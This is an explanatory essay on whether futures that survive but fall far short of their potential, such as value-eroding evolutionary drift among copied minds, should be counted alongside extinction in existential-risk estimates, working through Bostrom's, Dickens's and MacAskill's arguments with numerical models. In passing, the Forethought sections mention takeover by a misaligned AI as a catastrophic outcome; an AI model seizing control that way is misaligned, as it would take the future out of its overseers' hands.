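# Objections to Counting Flourishing Shortfalls Alongside Extinction in Existential Risk Estimates

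## Extinction, existential catastrophe and flourishing shortfalls

Existential risk is the risk of an event that would destroy all or most of the value or potential of humanity's future. Human extinction is the best-known example, and many people use "existential risk" and "extinction risk" interchangeably. Philosophers who study the long-term future usually also include futures in which civilization survives, perhaps for billions of years, but achieves very little of the good it could have. Some now go further and argue that even a pleasant future might fall so far short of the best available one that the shortfall should be counted alongside extinction when people list threats and estimate their probabilities. Others reject that proposal.

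### Extinction and the wider category

In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the best definition of extinction Greaves (2023) finds is the premature end of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life, where "sentient" means able to have experiences that feel good or bad. The end has to be premature to count as a catastrophe because, as Greaves points out, humanity will die out at some point whatever anyone does, if only because of the heat death of the universe. The definition covers more than the human species because the species does not matter for its own sake. If *Homo sapiens* slowly evolved into something else, or gave way to artificial successors with the same capacities for thought and well-being, nothing of value need be lost.

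Several outcomes look about as bad without meeting that definition. Greaves gives three examples. In the first, a nuclear war or a pandemic kills most people, the survivors live at subsistence level, and advanced civilization never returns. In the second, a totalitarian regime uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world, and most people born afterwards have bad lives. In the third, extreme climate change permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support, without bringing extinction closer. An analyst who tracked only extinction would count all three as survival.

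An "existential catastrophe" is an event that destroys all or most of the value or potential of humanity's future, whether or not anyone dies. Greaves compares several ways of making this definition precise. She has some sympathy with the complaint that "existential" is an odd word for events that may threaten nobody's existence, but suggests that a flourishing future can itself fail to exist.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the term into use, and from the start his definition included some outcomes in which humanity survives. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, called a risk existential if it threatened either to wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or to "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Most writers now quote the wording in Bostrom (2013), *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, which changes the second half to "the permanent and drastic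 destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Under both versions, the loss of potential must be permanent as well as drastic. Bostrom wrote that a Nazi-style Reich that lasted ten years would be horrible but would not qualify, because humanity could eventually recover.

Bostrom's 2002 paper sorted existential risks into four classes. Bangs are sudden extinctions. In a crunch, human life continues but never develops into a technologically transformed "posthuman" civilization. In a shriek, such a civilization arises but realizes only a narrow band of what is possible and desirable, for example because one power-hungry mind has shaped the world to its own preferences. In a whimper, a posthuman civilization evolves, gradually but irrevocably, until the things we value have disappeared or survive only to a minuscule degree. The first whimper he listed was the erosion of humanity's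 potential, or even of its core values, by evolutionary development. He described this scenario in an eleven-step appendix and thought it should weigh heavily in long-term strategy. He was content to leave the other whimper, conquest by aliens, to future generations.

Bostrom's 2013 paper redefined the classes of existential risk in terms of technological maturity, meaning a level of productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. Humanity may go extinct before reaching maturity, or stagnate below it forever. It may reach maturity in a "dismally and irremediably flawed" way, which Bostrom called flawed realization, or reach it in good condition and be ruined later. Harmful evolutionary and economic competition falls under flawed realization, in a subclass for civilizations whose good start cannot last. Bostrom noted that most earlier discussion had dealt only with extinction,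 and called the other classes "of comparable seriousness". Counting slow evolutionary erosion as an existential risk therefore restores part of the original classification.

### How value-eroding drift works

Value-eroding drift is gradual change, driven by competition and selection among agents, that removes what makes the future valuable. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, explains the mechanism, starting from a difference in how agents use their resources. Eudaemonic agents devote part of their resources to things they value for their own sake, such as humor, love, games, art, friendship and parenting. Fitness-maximizers put everything into whatever increases their wealth and numbers. The agents might be people, organizations or states, but Bostrom mostly has in mind uploads, which are minds transferred from brains to computers, where they can be copied at will.

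An agent cannot invest the resources it spends on music. If the music brings no competitive return, an agent that only maximizes fitness grows slightly faster. Its copies or descendants inherit its habits, so its type holds a slightly larger share of all resources with each round. This can happen even if no agent attacks another or wants the outcome.

Suppose that resources earn 3% a year and that eudaemonic agents own 99% of them at the start. These agents spend a third of their income on things they value for their own sake and reinvest the rest, so their resources grow at 2% a year. Fitness-maximizers reinvest all of their income, so their resources grow at 3%.

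| Year | Eudaemonic agents' share of all resources | Share of all income spent on things valued for their own sake | Eudaemonic agents' wealth, as a multiple of its starting level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 33% | 1 |
| 250 | 90% | 30% | about 140 |
| 500 | 43% | 14% | about 20,000 |
| 750 | 6% | 2% | about 2.8 million |
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.2% | about 400 million |

The two groups draw level after about 470 years. A smaller gap only slows the process, so growth rates of 2.9% and 3% would delay this to about 4,700 years. The example does require the gap to persist in the same direction. If art or friendship made agents more productive, the eudaemonic share would grow by the same calculation.

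The last column reflects a distinction Bostrom stresses between relative and absolute loss. Agents lose out relatively if their share of total wealth keeps shrinking, even while they grow richer every year, and absolutely if their wealth falls until they have nothing and die out. Near-perfect enforcement of property rights would limit the damage to relative loss, but Bostrom doubts that anyone could enforce rights so well over cosmic distances, and he counts even relative loss as a disaster. No real economy can multiply its wealth 400 million times over without reaching physical limits. Once it reaches them, every star system that fitness-maximizers have claimed leaves one fewer for eudaemonic agents to use.

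Bostrom argues that humans have not gone this way so far because they are out of evolutionary equilibrium. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate all the sperm he could to sperm banks, but hardly any men do. Human generations are also too long for selection to have caught up with modern conditions. Uploads, however, could copy themselves almost instantly, and their population might double in days. If each round of the example lasted a week, the thousand rounds would take about nineteen years. Agents who saw the result coming might also give up their unproductive pursuits, which would bring it about sooner.

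Restraint by a single state would not help much. A state that taxed fitness-maximizers and subsidized eudaemonic agents would fall behind states that did neither, and selection would start again among states. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, could restrain this selection.

One objection is that play and display evolved once, so they must have been adaptive. A peacock's tail, for example, signals fitness because only a fit bird can sustain such waste. Bostrom grants that future agents might keep art or humor as signals of this kind, but he gives several reasons for doubt. Flamboyant display in nature mostly serves sexual selection, and uploads may reproduce without sex. Less wasteful signals may replace such display, much as lenders now look at bank statements and ignore designer suits. And some wasteful signals, such as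 macho posturing that ends in gang violence, are not worth preserving. These reasons show only that valuable activities might stop being adaptive. Bostrom explicitly does not predict that they will, and he finds no strong reason for or against assuming that future conditions would favor the fitness-maximizers.

He describes two possible outcomes of this process. In one, uploads hand over more and more of their mental functions to specialized modules that are cheaper to run, until the economy contains no conscious beings. In the other, the workers remain conscious but do nothing except drab, repetitive labor. The first outcome is extinction by Greaves's definition, because no sentient life remains. Bostrom defines humanity as Earth-originating intelligent life, without requiring sentience, and classifies much the same world as flawed realization. The second outcome counts as survival under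 either definition.

### Flourishing shortfalls

A flourishing shortfall is a future in which civilization survives but realizes much less value than it could have. MacAskill's (2025) essay series *Better Futures*, written partly with Fin Moorhouse, sets the value of near-term extinction at zero and measures other futures against the best feasible one, which it places at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A future with at least 90% of the best feasible future's value is "near-best", and one with at least 50% is "mostly great".

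The percentages come from comparing each future with a gamble between the best feasible future and near-term extinction. A future is worth 50% if having it for certain would be as good as a 50% chance of the best future and a 50% chance of extinction. Likewise, a future worth 10% would be as good as a 10% chance of the best future and a 90% chance of extinction. Some futures are worth less than zero because they contain so much suffering that extinction would be better.

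MacAskill then divides the long-term outlook into "Surviving", the chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, and "Flourishing", the expected value of the future if that loss is avoided. The SF model approximates the future's expected value as the product of the two. MacAskill's illustrative figures, which he describes as close to his own views, are at least 80% for Surviving and at most 10% for Flourishing. At exactly 80% and 10%, the future's expected value is 8% of the value of the best feasible future.

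A Flourishing figure that low implies that some very good worlds are shortfalls. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people, all very happy and free to live almost as they like, on an Earth restored to health. They argue that even this might miss most of what is possible. On the total view, which ranks outcomes by their total well-being, a galaxy of such societies could be billions of times more valuable than a single society confined to the solar system. People in the smaller society would have no reason to notice anything missing. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a later essay that shares the concern with shortfalls, grants that common-sense morality rates this utopia at a significant fraction of the best. How a future scores therefore depends on a theory of value as well as on the facts about that future.

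The most severe shortfalls are also existential catastrophes. A permanent dictatorship worth 1% of the best feasible future, for example, is both. A permanent state of affairs worth 40% is a large shortfall but not an existential catastrophe, since much of humanity's potential survives. Convergence Analysis' terminology guide, *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, would call an event that led there a "non-existential trajectory change", and adds that the label does not mean the change is unimportant. *Beyond Existential Risk* goes further and asks why only drastic losses should count once non-extinction outcomes are considered.

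Drift can end at almost any point on this scale. Suppose that value is proportional to the resources eudaemonic agents hold, and that fitness-maximizers create no value. If the eudaemonic agents' share of resources stopped changing at half, half of the attainable value would remain. If it stopped at 0.6%, as in year 1,000 of the example, the outcome would be an existential catastrophe even though no dramatic event had occurred.

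### Risk tallies and three separate claims

A risk tally is a published probability, list or ranking of threats to humanity's long-term future. Bostrom produced an early one in 2002. He ranked the risks within each class roughly by probability and thought it misguided to put the chance of existential disaster, of whatever class, below 25%. In 2013 he reported that estimates of 10–20% total existential risk this century were fairly typical, but the two figures he cited in support cover only human extinction. An informal poll of experts gave a median 19% chance that humans will go extinct by 2100, and the Stern Review on the economics of climate change assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, which comes to 9.5% over a century. Readers cannot tell how much of such an existential risk estimate, if any, represents drift.

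Writers often conflate three questions about including flourishing shortfalls in existential risk estimates: how bad a shortfall would be, how likely it is, and whether it should be counted in the same number as extinction.

The claim about badness is that a shortfall, if it occurred, would be as bad as extinction or nearly so. On MacAskill's scale, this is true of a future worth 1% of the best but not of one worth 50%. Bostrom was describing losses that are both permanent and drastic when he wrote of comparable seriousness, so the phrase doesn't support treating milder shortfalls the same way.

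How likely a shortfall is does not follow from how bad it would be. A mild shortfall could be almost certain while a ruinous one remained very improbable. The sources also differ widely in what they claim about likelihood. Bostrom describes how drift could happen but declines to say that it will. MacAskill puts Flourishing at 10% or less, and so treats a large shortfall as the ordinary result of surviving.

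Someone could accept that shortfalls are terrible and probable and still want to report them separately from extinction. One reason comes from Bostrom, though he does not use it for this purpose. We can determine whether humanity has died out or stagnated by purely descriptive criteria, but calling a future a flawed realization requires a value judgment. Two forecasters who agreed on every fact about a world of joyless workers might still disagree about whether to include it in the tally, though they would agree about an empty planet. Conversely, a forecaster who thought drift very unlikely could still include it with a low probability, as Bostrom does with asteroid impacts in his list of bangs.

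## The argument for counting shortfalls with extinction

Dickens (2020), in *"Disappointing Futures" Might Be As Important As Existential Risks*, made an early attempt to compare shortfalls with existential catastrophes in both badness and likelihood. He calls a future disappointing if humans do not go extinct and civilization avoids collapse and dystopia but never realizes its potential. In his leading example, present trends continue. About ten billion people live on Earth, all of them wealthy by today's standards and somewhat happier than people are now. Wild animals still suffer in vast numbers, nobody settles another planet, and the expanding sun ends life on Earth after a few billion years.

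### Dickens's argument

The argument has four steps:

1. The importance of a possible future is how good or bad it would be, weighted by its probability.
2. Disappointing futures and existential catastrophes both fall so far short of the best possible outcome that they are comparably bad.
3. They are about equally probable, to within a factor of ten.
4. Therefore they are about equally important.

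A factor of ten is a wide margin. Someone who gave a disappointing future a 5% chance and an existential catastrophe a 50% chance would accept step 3 and could still think catastrophe ten times as important. Dickens is also arguing only about the size of the problem. He gives a one-in-three chance that extra work on disappointing futures does more good than extra work on existential risk.

Dickens prefers to keep the categories apart rather than combine them in a single tally, because people who work on existential risk nearly always have near-term disasters in mind, and because disappointing futures may need different remedies. A commenter on his essay disagreed, arguing that a disappointing future is an existential catastrophe by definition because it loses humanity's potential. An argument from equal importance to a shared tally that doesn't rely on a definition needs the further premise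 that a tally should include every outcome of comparable importance.

An example in *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests why someone might want that premise. In the example, small terrorist groups have acquired bioweapons that could kill everyone on Earth. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but it would also entrench authoritarian control and make the whole future 5% less valuable. If the future is worth 1 when humanity survives without the government, the expected value is 0.99 without the government and 0.95 with it. Anyone who considered only the risk of extinction would choose the government, even though it lowers the expected value. The example is a good reason to count shortfalls, but counting them separately from extinction would prevent the mistake just as well as counting the two together.

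### How bad and how likely

To show how bad a disappointing future could be, Dickens imagines that humanity is equally likely to go extinct, survive but stay on Earth, or populate the galaxy, which would be a trillion times better than staying. He concludes that eliminating the Earth-bound outcome would be a trillion times better than eliminating extinction. This assumes, as a footnote explains, that every world saved from extinction stays on Earth. If those worlds instead split evenly between Earth and the galaxy, the factor drops from a trillion to two. How a shortfall compares with extinction therefore depends heavily on what would happen to the worlds saved from extinction.

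The comparison also depends on moral assumptions. Staying on Earth, or failing to fill the universe with beings far happier than humans, is a disaster only on something like the total view. Counting wild-animal suffering as a disaster requires a different premise, that animals matter. Dickens points out that a reader has to accept only one such example for the argument to work.

Dickens gives several reasons to expect disappointment and says he is leaving out the reasons on the other side. Economic growth has mostly helped those who can trade, and wild animals and people who might never exist have nothing to trade. People often fail to act on values they already hold: in a 2015 Gallup poll, 32% of respondents said that animals should have the same rights as people, though only about 5% of the population is vegetarian. Settling other planets is very hard and promises no obvious profit. Natural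 selection may also favor agents who spend only on themselves over altruists. This could be catastrophic if beings that suffer outcompete happy ones, or merely disappointing if few people care to create new happy lives. Dickens finds all these arguments plausible but none strongly compelling.

He thinks nobody can reasonably put the probability of a disappointing future below about 5%, and compares that minimum with older estimates of 25–50% for existential catastrophe. His own rough figures are much higher than the minimum. He gives a fast existential catastrophe one chance in two. He gives a long-lasting civilization that is net negative or only weakly positive one chance in three, and one that does some good but far less than it could one in six. He gives civilization one chance in 50 of achieving its potential. The figures add up to slightly more than 100% because he didn't want them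 to look too precise.

For other opinions, Dickens polled a Facebook group for effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. Twelve replied.

| Question: what is the chance that... | Mean | Median | Standard deviation | Interquartile range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| humanity achieves its long-term potential? | 19% | 8% | 23 points | 23 points |
| civilization survives without dystopia but never achieves its potential? | 39% | 40% | 35 points | 62 points |
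| the long-term future is better than today, but less than 1,000 times better? | 41% | 40% | 39 points | 71 points |

Subtracting the first two means from 100% leaves 42% for existential catastrophe, so on average the respondents thought catastrophe and disappointment about equally likely. But the answers to every question ranged from 0.1% or less to 90% or more. The twelve respondents were volunteers from a group with a shared outlook, and even if they had been a random sample, a conventional 95% confidence interval around the mean of 39% would run from about 17% to 61%.

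The wording is also a problem. Some respondents gave very different answers to the last two questions, which Dickens had intended as two versions of the same idea. The 1,000-fold limit also fits badly with his own view of what is possible. If populating the galaxy would make the future a trillion times better, a world 10,000 times better than today's would still lack nearly all of the possible value, yet it falls outside the third question. The poll shows that a few people who had probably thought about the matter did not dismiss disappointing futures, but it cannot show that such futures are as likely as catastrophe.

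Dickens also collected three published forecasts, including his own, of the probability that intelligence from Earth will colonize the whole galaxy. They were 50%, 20% and 10%. The forecaster who gave 10% said he would put very little weight on his answers, many of which were highly unstable.

### Deriving the SF model

MacAskill's argument compares the expected value lost by failing to survive with the expected value lost by surviving but falling short, so it does not require shortfalls and catastrophes to be equally probable. *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), the supplement to his series published by the research organization Forethought, derives the SF model behind this comparison.

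The derivation measures value by the difference that Earth-originating intelligent life makes to the universe. It first splits the expected value of an action into a part before 2100 and a part after. Longtermists think that the later part matters far more, so Forethought drops the earlier one. If failing to survive this century is worth zero, the expected value of the future is then

P(survival this century) × expected value given survival this century.

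Civilization might get through this century and perish in a later one. Forethought treats those futures as worth roughly nothing as well, since almost all potential value lies in the very distant future. The expected value of the future becomes a product of three factors:

P(survival this century) × P(survival in later centuries, given survival in this one) × expected value given both.

Forethought then assumes that nobody today can change the middle factor. If so, it multiplies the value of every option equally and cannot affect which option is best, so Forethought divides it out, leaving S (Surviving) and F (Flourishing). The product S × F therefore ranks actions but can overstate the future's expected value. For example, MacAskill's illustrative 80% and 10% give a product of 8%, but if civilization had only an even chance of lasting through later centuries, the expected value would be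 4% of the value of the best feasible future.

### Comparing the two gaps

At those illustrative values, S is 20 percentage points below its ceiling and F is 90 points below. Cutting the Survival gap by 1% raises S from 80% to 80.2% and the product from 8% to 8.02%. Cutting the Flourishing gap by 1% raises F from 10% to 10.9% and the product from 8% to 8.72%. The gains are 0.02 and 0.72 percentage points, so cutting the Flourishing gap raises the product 36 times as much.

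Closing the gaps completely gives the same ratio. Guaranteeing survival would add 2% of the value of the best feasible future, while guaranteeing the best feasible future if humanity survives would add 72%. MacAskill notes that raising F from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing all risk to survival.

The general formula for the ratio is S(1 − F) / [F(1 − S)]. It is greater than 1 whenever S is greater than F, so the argument does not depend on survival being likely. Someone who gave humanity only a 30% chance of surviving the century would still get a ratio of almost 4 with F at 10%.

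| Surviving | Flourishing | Value of a 1% cut in the Flourishing gap, relative to a 1% cut in the Survival gap | Value of one more point of Flourishing, relative to one more point of Surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 80% | 10% | 36 | 8 |
| 95% | 5% | 361 | 19 |
| 99% | 1% | 9,801 | 99 |

Forethought considers the range from 1.9 to 9,801 reasonable and settles on a ratio on the order of 100. The highest figures depend heavily on the choice of measure. When Survival is 99% and Flourishing is 1%, cutting the Survival gap by 1% raises Survival by only 0.01 percentage points, while cutting the Flourishing gap by 1% raises Flourishing by 0.99 points. Comparing one-point increases in each instead gives a ratio of 99. Neither measure accounts for how much effort the changes would take, but Forethought guesses that the lower tractability of work on Flourishing roughly offsets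 its greater neglect.

The argument then depends on whether F is really so low. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that it is, because the value of a future behaves like a product of many factors, so one serious flaw can ruin an otherwise excellent world. A rich and peaceful civilization might mistreat digital minds. It might fill space with blissful beings who have no friendships, knowledge or autonomy, and turn out to be wrong about what makes a life go well. Or it might let whoever reaches other star systems first keep them. Suppose there were ten such factors and a civilization scored 80% on each. Its future would be worth about 11% of the best possible future if the factors multiply, but 80% if they are averaged. The low figure for F therefore depends on how the parts of a good future combine, as well as on how many mistakes people make.

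F is also an average, and a few excellent futures may supply most of it. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *The Case For Trying To Make Good Futures Better*, uses a model with this feature. The blogger, who works for Forethought, supposes a 10% chance of extinction, a 10% chance of a near-best future given survival, and a value of 1% for every other surviving future. Counting a near-best future as 100%, F comes to 10.9%, and near-best futures supply more than nine-tenths of it. In this model the entire risk of extinction costs as much as a fall of about 1.2 percentage points in the chance of a near-best future. (The post gives 1.9, but its inputs yield the lower figure.)

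Preventing human extinction is also less valuable if another civilization could replace ours, because the whole value of the future would not be lost. Forethought thinks that if only *Homo sapiens* died out, another species on Earth would probably develop a civilization eventually. It gives about even odds that aliens would settle this region of space if nothing from Earth did.

The other consideration is that a world that needs saving is probably badly run. Forethought imagines that the world is equally likely to be well run, with F at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with F at 1% and a 38% risk. On average, F is 10% and the risk is 20%. If someone prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95% chance that they saved the badly run world, because catastrophes are 19 times as likely there. The expected value of the future they saved is therefore 1.9%.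 Forethought also mentions a consideration on the other side, but gives it less weight. If computers can in principle get far more out of each calculation than they do now, AI takeover is more likely, but the futures that escape it could also contain more value.

### Where severe drift falls

Forethought gives "survival" a technical meaning in its model. Humanity survives the century if nothing happens by 2100 that essentially guarantees a future of near-zero value, meaning one within 0.1 percentage points of zero. The definition uses a range around zero because much current work on existential risk aims to prevent outcomes such as takeover by a misaligned AI, which might leave a future worth slightly more or less than nothing. If only a value of exactly zero counted as failing to survive, nearly all of that work would count as work on Flourishing, and comparing survival with Flourishing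 would no longer be useful.

Severe drift can count as either survival or non-survival. If the drift in the earlier example of eudaemonic agents and fitness-maximizers stopped for good in year 1,000, with 0.6% of the attainable value left, the outcome would lower F but still count as survival. If the drift continued, the value left would drop below 0.1% in about year 1,180, and the outcome would count as non-survival in the model, provided that it was already unpreventable by 2100. *Beyond Existential Risk* likewise counts it as an existential catastrophe if evolutionary processes irrevocably erode everything of value.

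Slow drift might also not become unstoppable until, say, 2300. It would then belong to the factor for survival in later centuries, which the derivation holds constant and drops. Forethought acknowledges that people today may have some influence over that factor, but thinks that allowing for this would strengthen its case, because protecting later centuries probably has more in common with work on Flourishing than with work on near-term survival. Still, neither S nor F measures how much of the loss comes from drift.

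Moving the line between survival and catastrophe can greatly change the ratio. Suppose that F is 10% because half of the surviving futures are worth 1% and half are worth 19%. With S at 80%, the ratio is 36. Bostrom's definition of existential risk covers any permanent and drastic loss of potential, so the 1% futures would count as catastrophes. S would then fall to 40%, F would rise to 19%, and the ratio would drop to about 3, even though the value and probability of each possible future would stay the same. The figure of 36 therefore cannot show that mild shortfalls matter more than existential catastrophes in Bostrom's sense, because much of the Flourishing gap may consist of such catastrophes.

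The near-zero rule can also have strange implications for pleasant futures. On the total view, the common-sense utopia of a hundred billion happy people might be worth far less than a thousandth of a settled galaxy. If humanity locked in that utopia this century, the outcome would count as a failure to survive. Moorhouse, answering questions in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* in 2026, warned readers not to think of a "near-zero" world as barren or hollow. He wrote that its joy and freedom would be real and could far exceed all the good that people have enjoyed so far.

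Forethought concedes that its line can be unintuitive, because some AI takeovers and human coups count as not surviving while others only reduce F. It considered dividing futures by whether humans control them, but found that boundary very blurry, and some futures outside human control might be quite valuable.

### Futures worse than extinction

The ratios all assume that F is positive. If F were negative, survival would make the expected outcome worse, and the comparison between the two gaps would no longer work. One participant in the discussion thread challenged this assumption with an argument similar to the worry about drift. The participant argued that people may modify themselves and their descendants, and that evolutionary pressures may select which beliefs persist. Future people would then be very different from us, so, on this argument, we should expect the future to be neutral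 in value. Moorhouse agreed that the series leaves out negative futures. He said they did this to keep the argument focused, and that neither he nor MacAskill considers such futures very unlikely or worth ignoring.

MacAskill gives some reasons for that focus, though he is far from certain that they settle the priority. He expects people to miss chances to create good things more often than they create bad ones, and he thinks the risk of suffering on an astronomical scale is hard to reduce. On the other side, he estimates that suffering and other bads deserve about 4 to 10 times the weight of goods such as happiness.

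The SF model can include negative futures in the average, but the average doesn't show whether there are any. F might be 10% because every surviving future is worth 10%, or because half are worth 40% and half are worth −20%. The ratio is 36 in both cases. In the second case, replacing the negative futures with empty ones would double F without making any good future better.

Negative futures matter even more when one considers which worlds need saving. If the badly run world in Forethought's example had an F of −2% and the well-run world 22%, the average would still be 10%, but the expected value of a rescued future would be −0.8%, so preventing the catastrophe would do harm on average. Forethought acknowledges this possibility in a footnote. Dickens includes such outcomes more readily and suggests that a galaxy full of humans and suffering wild animals could be worse than extinction.

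### What each objection attacks

The objection that drift may be reversible applies to the claim about badness. F measures the value of the whole future, so a thousand bad years followed by a full recovery would barely lower it. If civilization can usually undo drift, many apparent shortfalls only delay flourishing.

Someone who thinks unrealized potential harms nobody also disputes that a shortfall is bad, but for a moral reason. Dickens and MacAskill both measure loss against the best possible future. But on a person-affecting view, a happy civilization that never creates trillions of additional people may have lost nothing, even if we are certain that it never will.

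The convergence objection is that large shortfalls are unlikely. If people who reflect freely tend to reach the right values and act on them, most surviving futures will be good and F will be high. If S and F are both 80%, the ratio falls from 36 to 1.

An opponent who doubts that anyone can improve the long-run trajectory may accept all the figures for badness and likelihood but dispute whether a larger problem deserves more effort. If a 1% cut in the Flourishing gap takes more than 36 times as much effort as a 1% cut in the Survival gap, it is a worse use of that effort.

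The objection that a mixed estimate is hard to compare with others applies only to combining shortfalls and extinction in one number, not to considering them equally important. Dickens could accept this objection without giving up any of his argument, since he thought disappointing futures were about as important as existential catastrophes but still kept them in separate categories.

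## Whether drift can be reversed when extinction cannot

Extinction leaves no one to repair the loss, whereas the agents in a civilization that has drifted, or their descendants, may notice what has gone wrong and correct it. The objection is therefore that a flourishing shortfall is usually only a delay and shouldn't be counted alongside extinction. Someone who makes this objection can grant that drift is likely and that life under it would be bad, but still dispute how much of the future it would take up.

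Bostrom's definition of existential risk already excludes temporary losses, so we need to know how often drift is permanent. Greaves describes a case in which a temporary loss could be as large as the loss from extinction. A sadist creates a vast number of people this century, more than could be expected to live after 2200, and all of them live lives of torture. After 2200, things return to normal. Greaves calls the case unrealistic and suggests that requiring permanence would keep it out of the definition.

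### How long a correctable shortfall lasts

Suppose a civilization has 10,000 centuries ahead and has drifted into a state worth nothing. Each century it has a 1% chance of permanently correcting its course. On average the correction takes 100 centuries, which is 1% of the period. Extinction at the same moment would lose the whole period's value, so on these assumptions the shortfall is about a hundredth as bad.

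If there is a 10% chance that correction is impossible, the expected length of the shortfall becomes 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,090 centuries, or 10.9% of the period. The permanent case accounts for 92% of that length.

| Chance that correction is impossible | Expected length of the shortfall, in centuries | Share of the period | Part of the expected loss that comes from the permanent case |
|---|---|---|---|
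| 0% | 100 | 1% | none |
| 1% | 199 | 2% | 50% |
| 10% | 1,090 | 10.9% | 92% |
| 50% | 5,050 | 50.5% | 99% |

An average chance of correction would hide this. In the 10% row, the average chance in the first century is 0.9%, and a civilization with a constant 0.9% chance per century would recover in about 111 centuries. The expected delay in that row is nearly ten times longer because it depends mostly on the cases in which the chance is zero.

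It also matters whether a small chance of escape recurs. Greaves describes a global dictatorship that is very likely to last until humanity dies out but has about a 1% chance of being overthrown at some point. A 1% chance every century leaves 1% of the future under the dictatorship, while a 1% chance in total leaves at least 99% of the future under it. Greaves counts the second case as an existential catastrophe despite the chance of escape. If the overthrow happened, she suggests, we could call it an "existential eucatastrophe", an event as good as an existential catastrophe is bad.

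Two assumptions in the illustration favor the objection. The first is that correction restores everything. In the earlier example of eudaemonic agents and fitness-maximizers, anyone who stopped the process in year 1,000 would start with 0.6% of all resources and would have to win back the rest or do without it. The second is that a corrected civilization never drifts again. If it had a 1% chance of relapse each century, it would spend about half of the 10,000 centuries in the shortfall, even though every episode was reversible.

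### The option-value argument

A related argument for preventing extinction is that survival keeps our options open. We don't know what ultimately matters or whether the future will be good, and better-informed descendants can decide what to do only if humanity survives. Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long-Term Future*, finds versions of this argument in Bostrom's 2013 paper and in MacAskill's work. MacAskill wrote in 2014 that if humanity continues to exist, it can always let itself go extinct later.

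Rozendal criticizes the argument in a part of the thesis titled *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*. Keeping an option open is valuable when we are uncertain whether we will need it and when losing it would be irreversible or hard to reverse. Both conditions seem to hold for civilization. But the option also has to be usable, so future people must be able to change course and must want to if the future looks bad. Rozendal thinks that people with both the ability and the motivation would be wise, powerful and well coordinated, and that their future would probably be good already. In most bad futures, people would lack the ability or the motivation to change course.

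Brauner and Grosse-Holz make the same criticism in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, although they favor reducing extinction risk. They expect most of the future's disvalue to come from indifferent or malicious agents, who would make worse decisions than we would. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, a post, collects several such criticisms, including one from the researcher Lukas Gloor. He expects most future suffering to come from irreversible accidents that leave compassionate people without control. Gloor still thinks option value makes preventing extinction quite a bit more important, partly because our descendants will know more about the world.

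These critics have in mind futures that are worse than nothing, and mostly the option of ending civilization or not settling space, but their point also applies to drift with some force. Late in the earlier example, hardly anyone has both the ability and the motivation to go back, because the eudaemonic agents who want to do so hold less than 1% of the resources, and the fitness-maximizers who hold nearly all the rest don't want to.

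Early in the drift, though, many agents have both the ability and the motive to reverse it. In year 250 the eudaemonic agents still hold 90% of all resources, and they could see where the trend is leading. Rozendal's argument is strongest for a civilization whose abilities and motives have settled. It is weaker for gradual drift, because wise and powerful people can live in a good society that is on a bad course. A mild shortfall may also leave people free, educated and peaceful, lacking only a reason to want something better. Survival therefore has real option value if someone catches the drift early, but much less once selection has shifted most resources away from the eudaemonic agents.

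### Whether extinction is permanent

Extinction itself is not strictly final, though the objection also assumes it is. Greaves points out that a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore an extinct humanity down to the last atom. This is too unlikely to plan around, but it means that reversible and irreversible losses differ only in how likely they are to be reversed.

The replacement civilizations mentioned earlier are a more serious possibility. MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) puts the chance of a successor species at more than 50% if most other mammals survived, and the chance of alien settlement at around 50% if no successor evolved. If both chances were exactly 50%, the chance that nobody would replace us would be 25%. If the replacements would be as good as we are, preventing human extinction is then worth about 75% less than if nobody could replace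 us.

By Greaves's definition, intelligent, sentient life from Earth would not have ended for good if another such species arose there. Aliens would be a replacement for it. Either way, the death of *Homo sapiens* would be a smaller loss than the objection supposes. In the illustration, a shortfall with a 10% chance of being permanent means losing 10.9% of the future. That is about a ninth of the loss from extinction if extinction means losing everything, but nearly half if it means losing only 25%.

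Bostrom is less hopeful about replacements. He thinks it "very far from certain" that a new intelligent species would evolve, especially since many catastrophes that killed every human would also kill the great apes. Such a species might also lack the qualities we have reason to value. If replacements were only half as good as human civilization, extinction would eliminate 62.5% of the future's value on Forethought's odds. Replacement also differs from reversal because, as Rozendal notes, even if another civilization might arise, nobody could choose to bring it about in light of new information.

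Extinction leaves room for a successor, whereas a drifted civilization that has spread through space still occupies the planets and stars that another species or aliens might have used. Its most competitive members may also be good at keeping them. If replacement is as likely as Forethought thinks, severe drift could be harder to undo than extinction.

### Why drift is hard to reverse

Selection moves resources to agents who do not want to go back, and the remaining agents cannot reverse the drift unless enough of the others cooperate. Bostrom considers two ways of stopping it.

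One response is to prevent fitness-maximizers from arising. Advanced agents could easily avoid copying errors, for example by checking each copied mind against the original before running it. They would find it much harder to predict what happens when minds learn, grow, or combine parts in new ways. To rule out every unwelcome result, they might have to ban experiment and social change, and Bostrom thinks such a fossilized world would itself be undesirable. Prevention would also come too late, because some people alive today would gladly make many copies of themselves and give up leisure if it helped them to spread. He sees no practical and ethical way to remove them.

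The other way is to change what competition rewards, through taxes and subsidies like those described earlier. Such a policy wouldn't have to get rid of every other kind of agent. Robots with no experiences might be useful if they increased the total resources available to everyone else. Bostrom doubts that voluntary spending would be enough. A million people might want eudaemonic agents to exist in the distant future, but each person's contribution would make almost no difference, so each would spend the money on something else.

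Because a single state could not keep up these taxes and subsidies for long, Bostrom proposes a singleton, which need not be a dictator or even a government. In *What is a Singleton?*, he suggests that one could form if all sufficiently advanced cultures came to share basic values, or if a single moral code spread everywhere and its followers favored one another.

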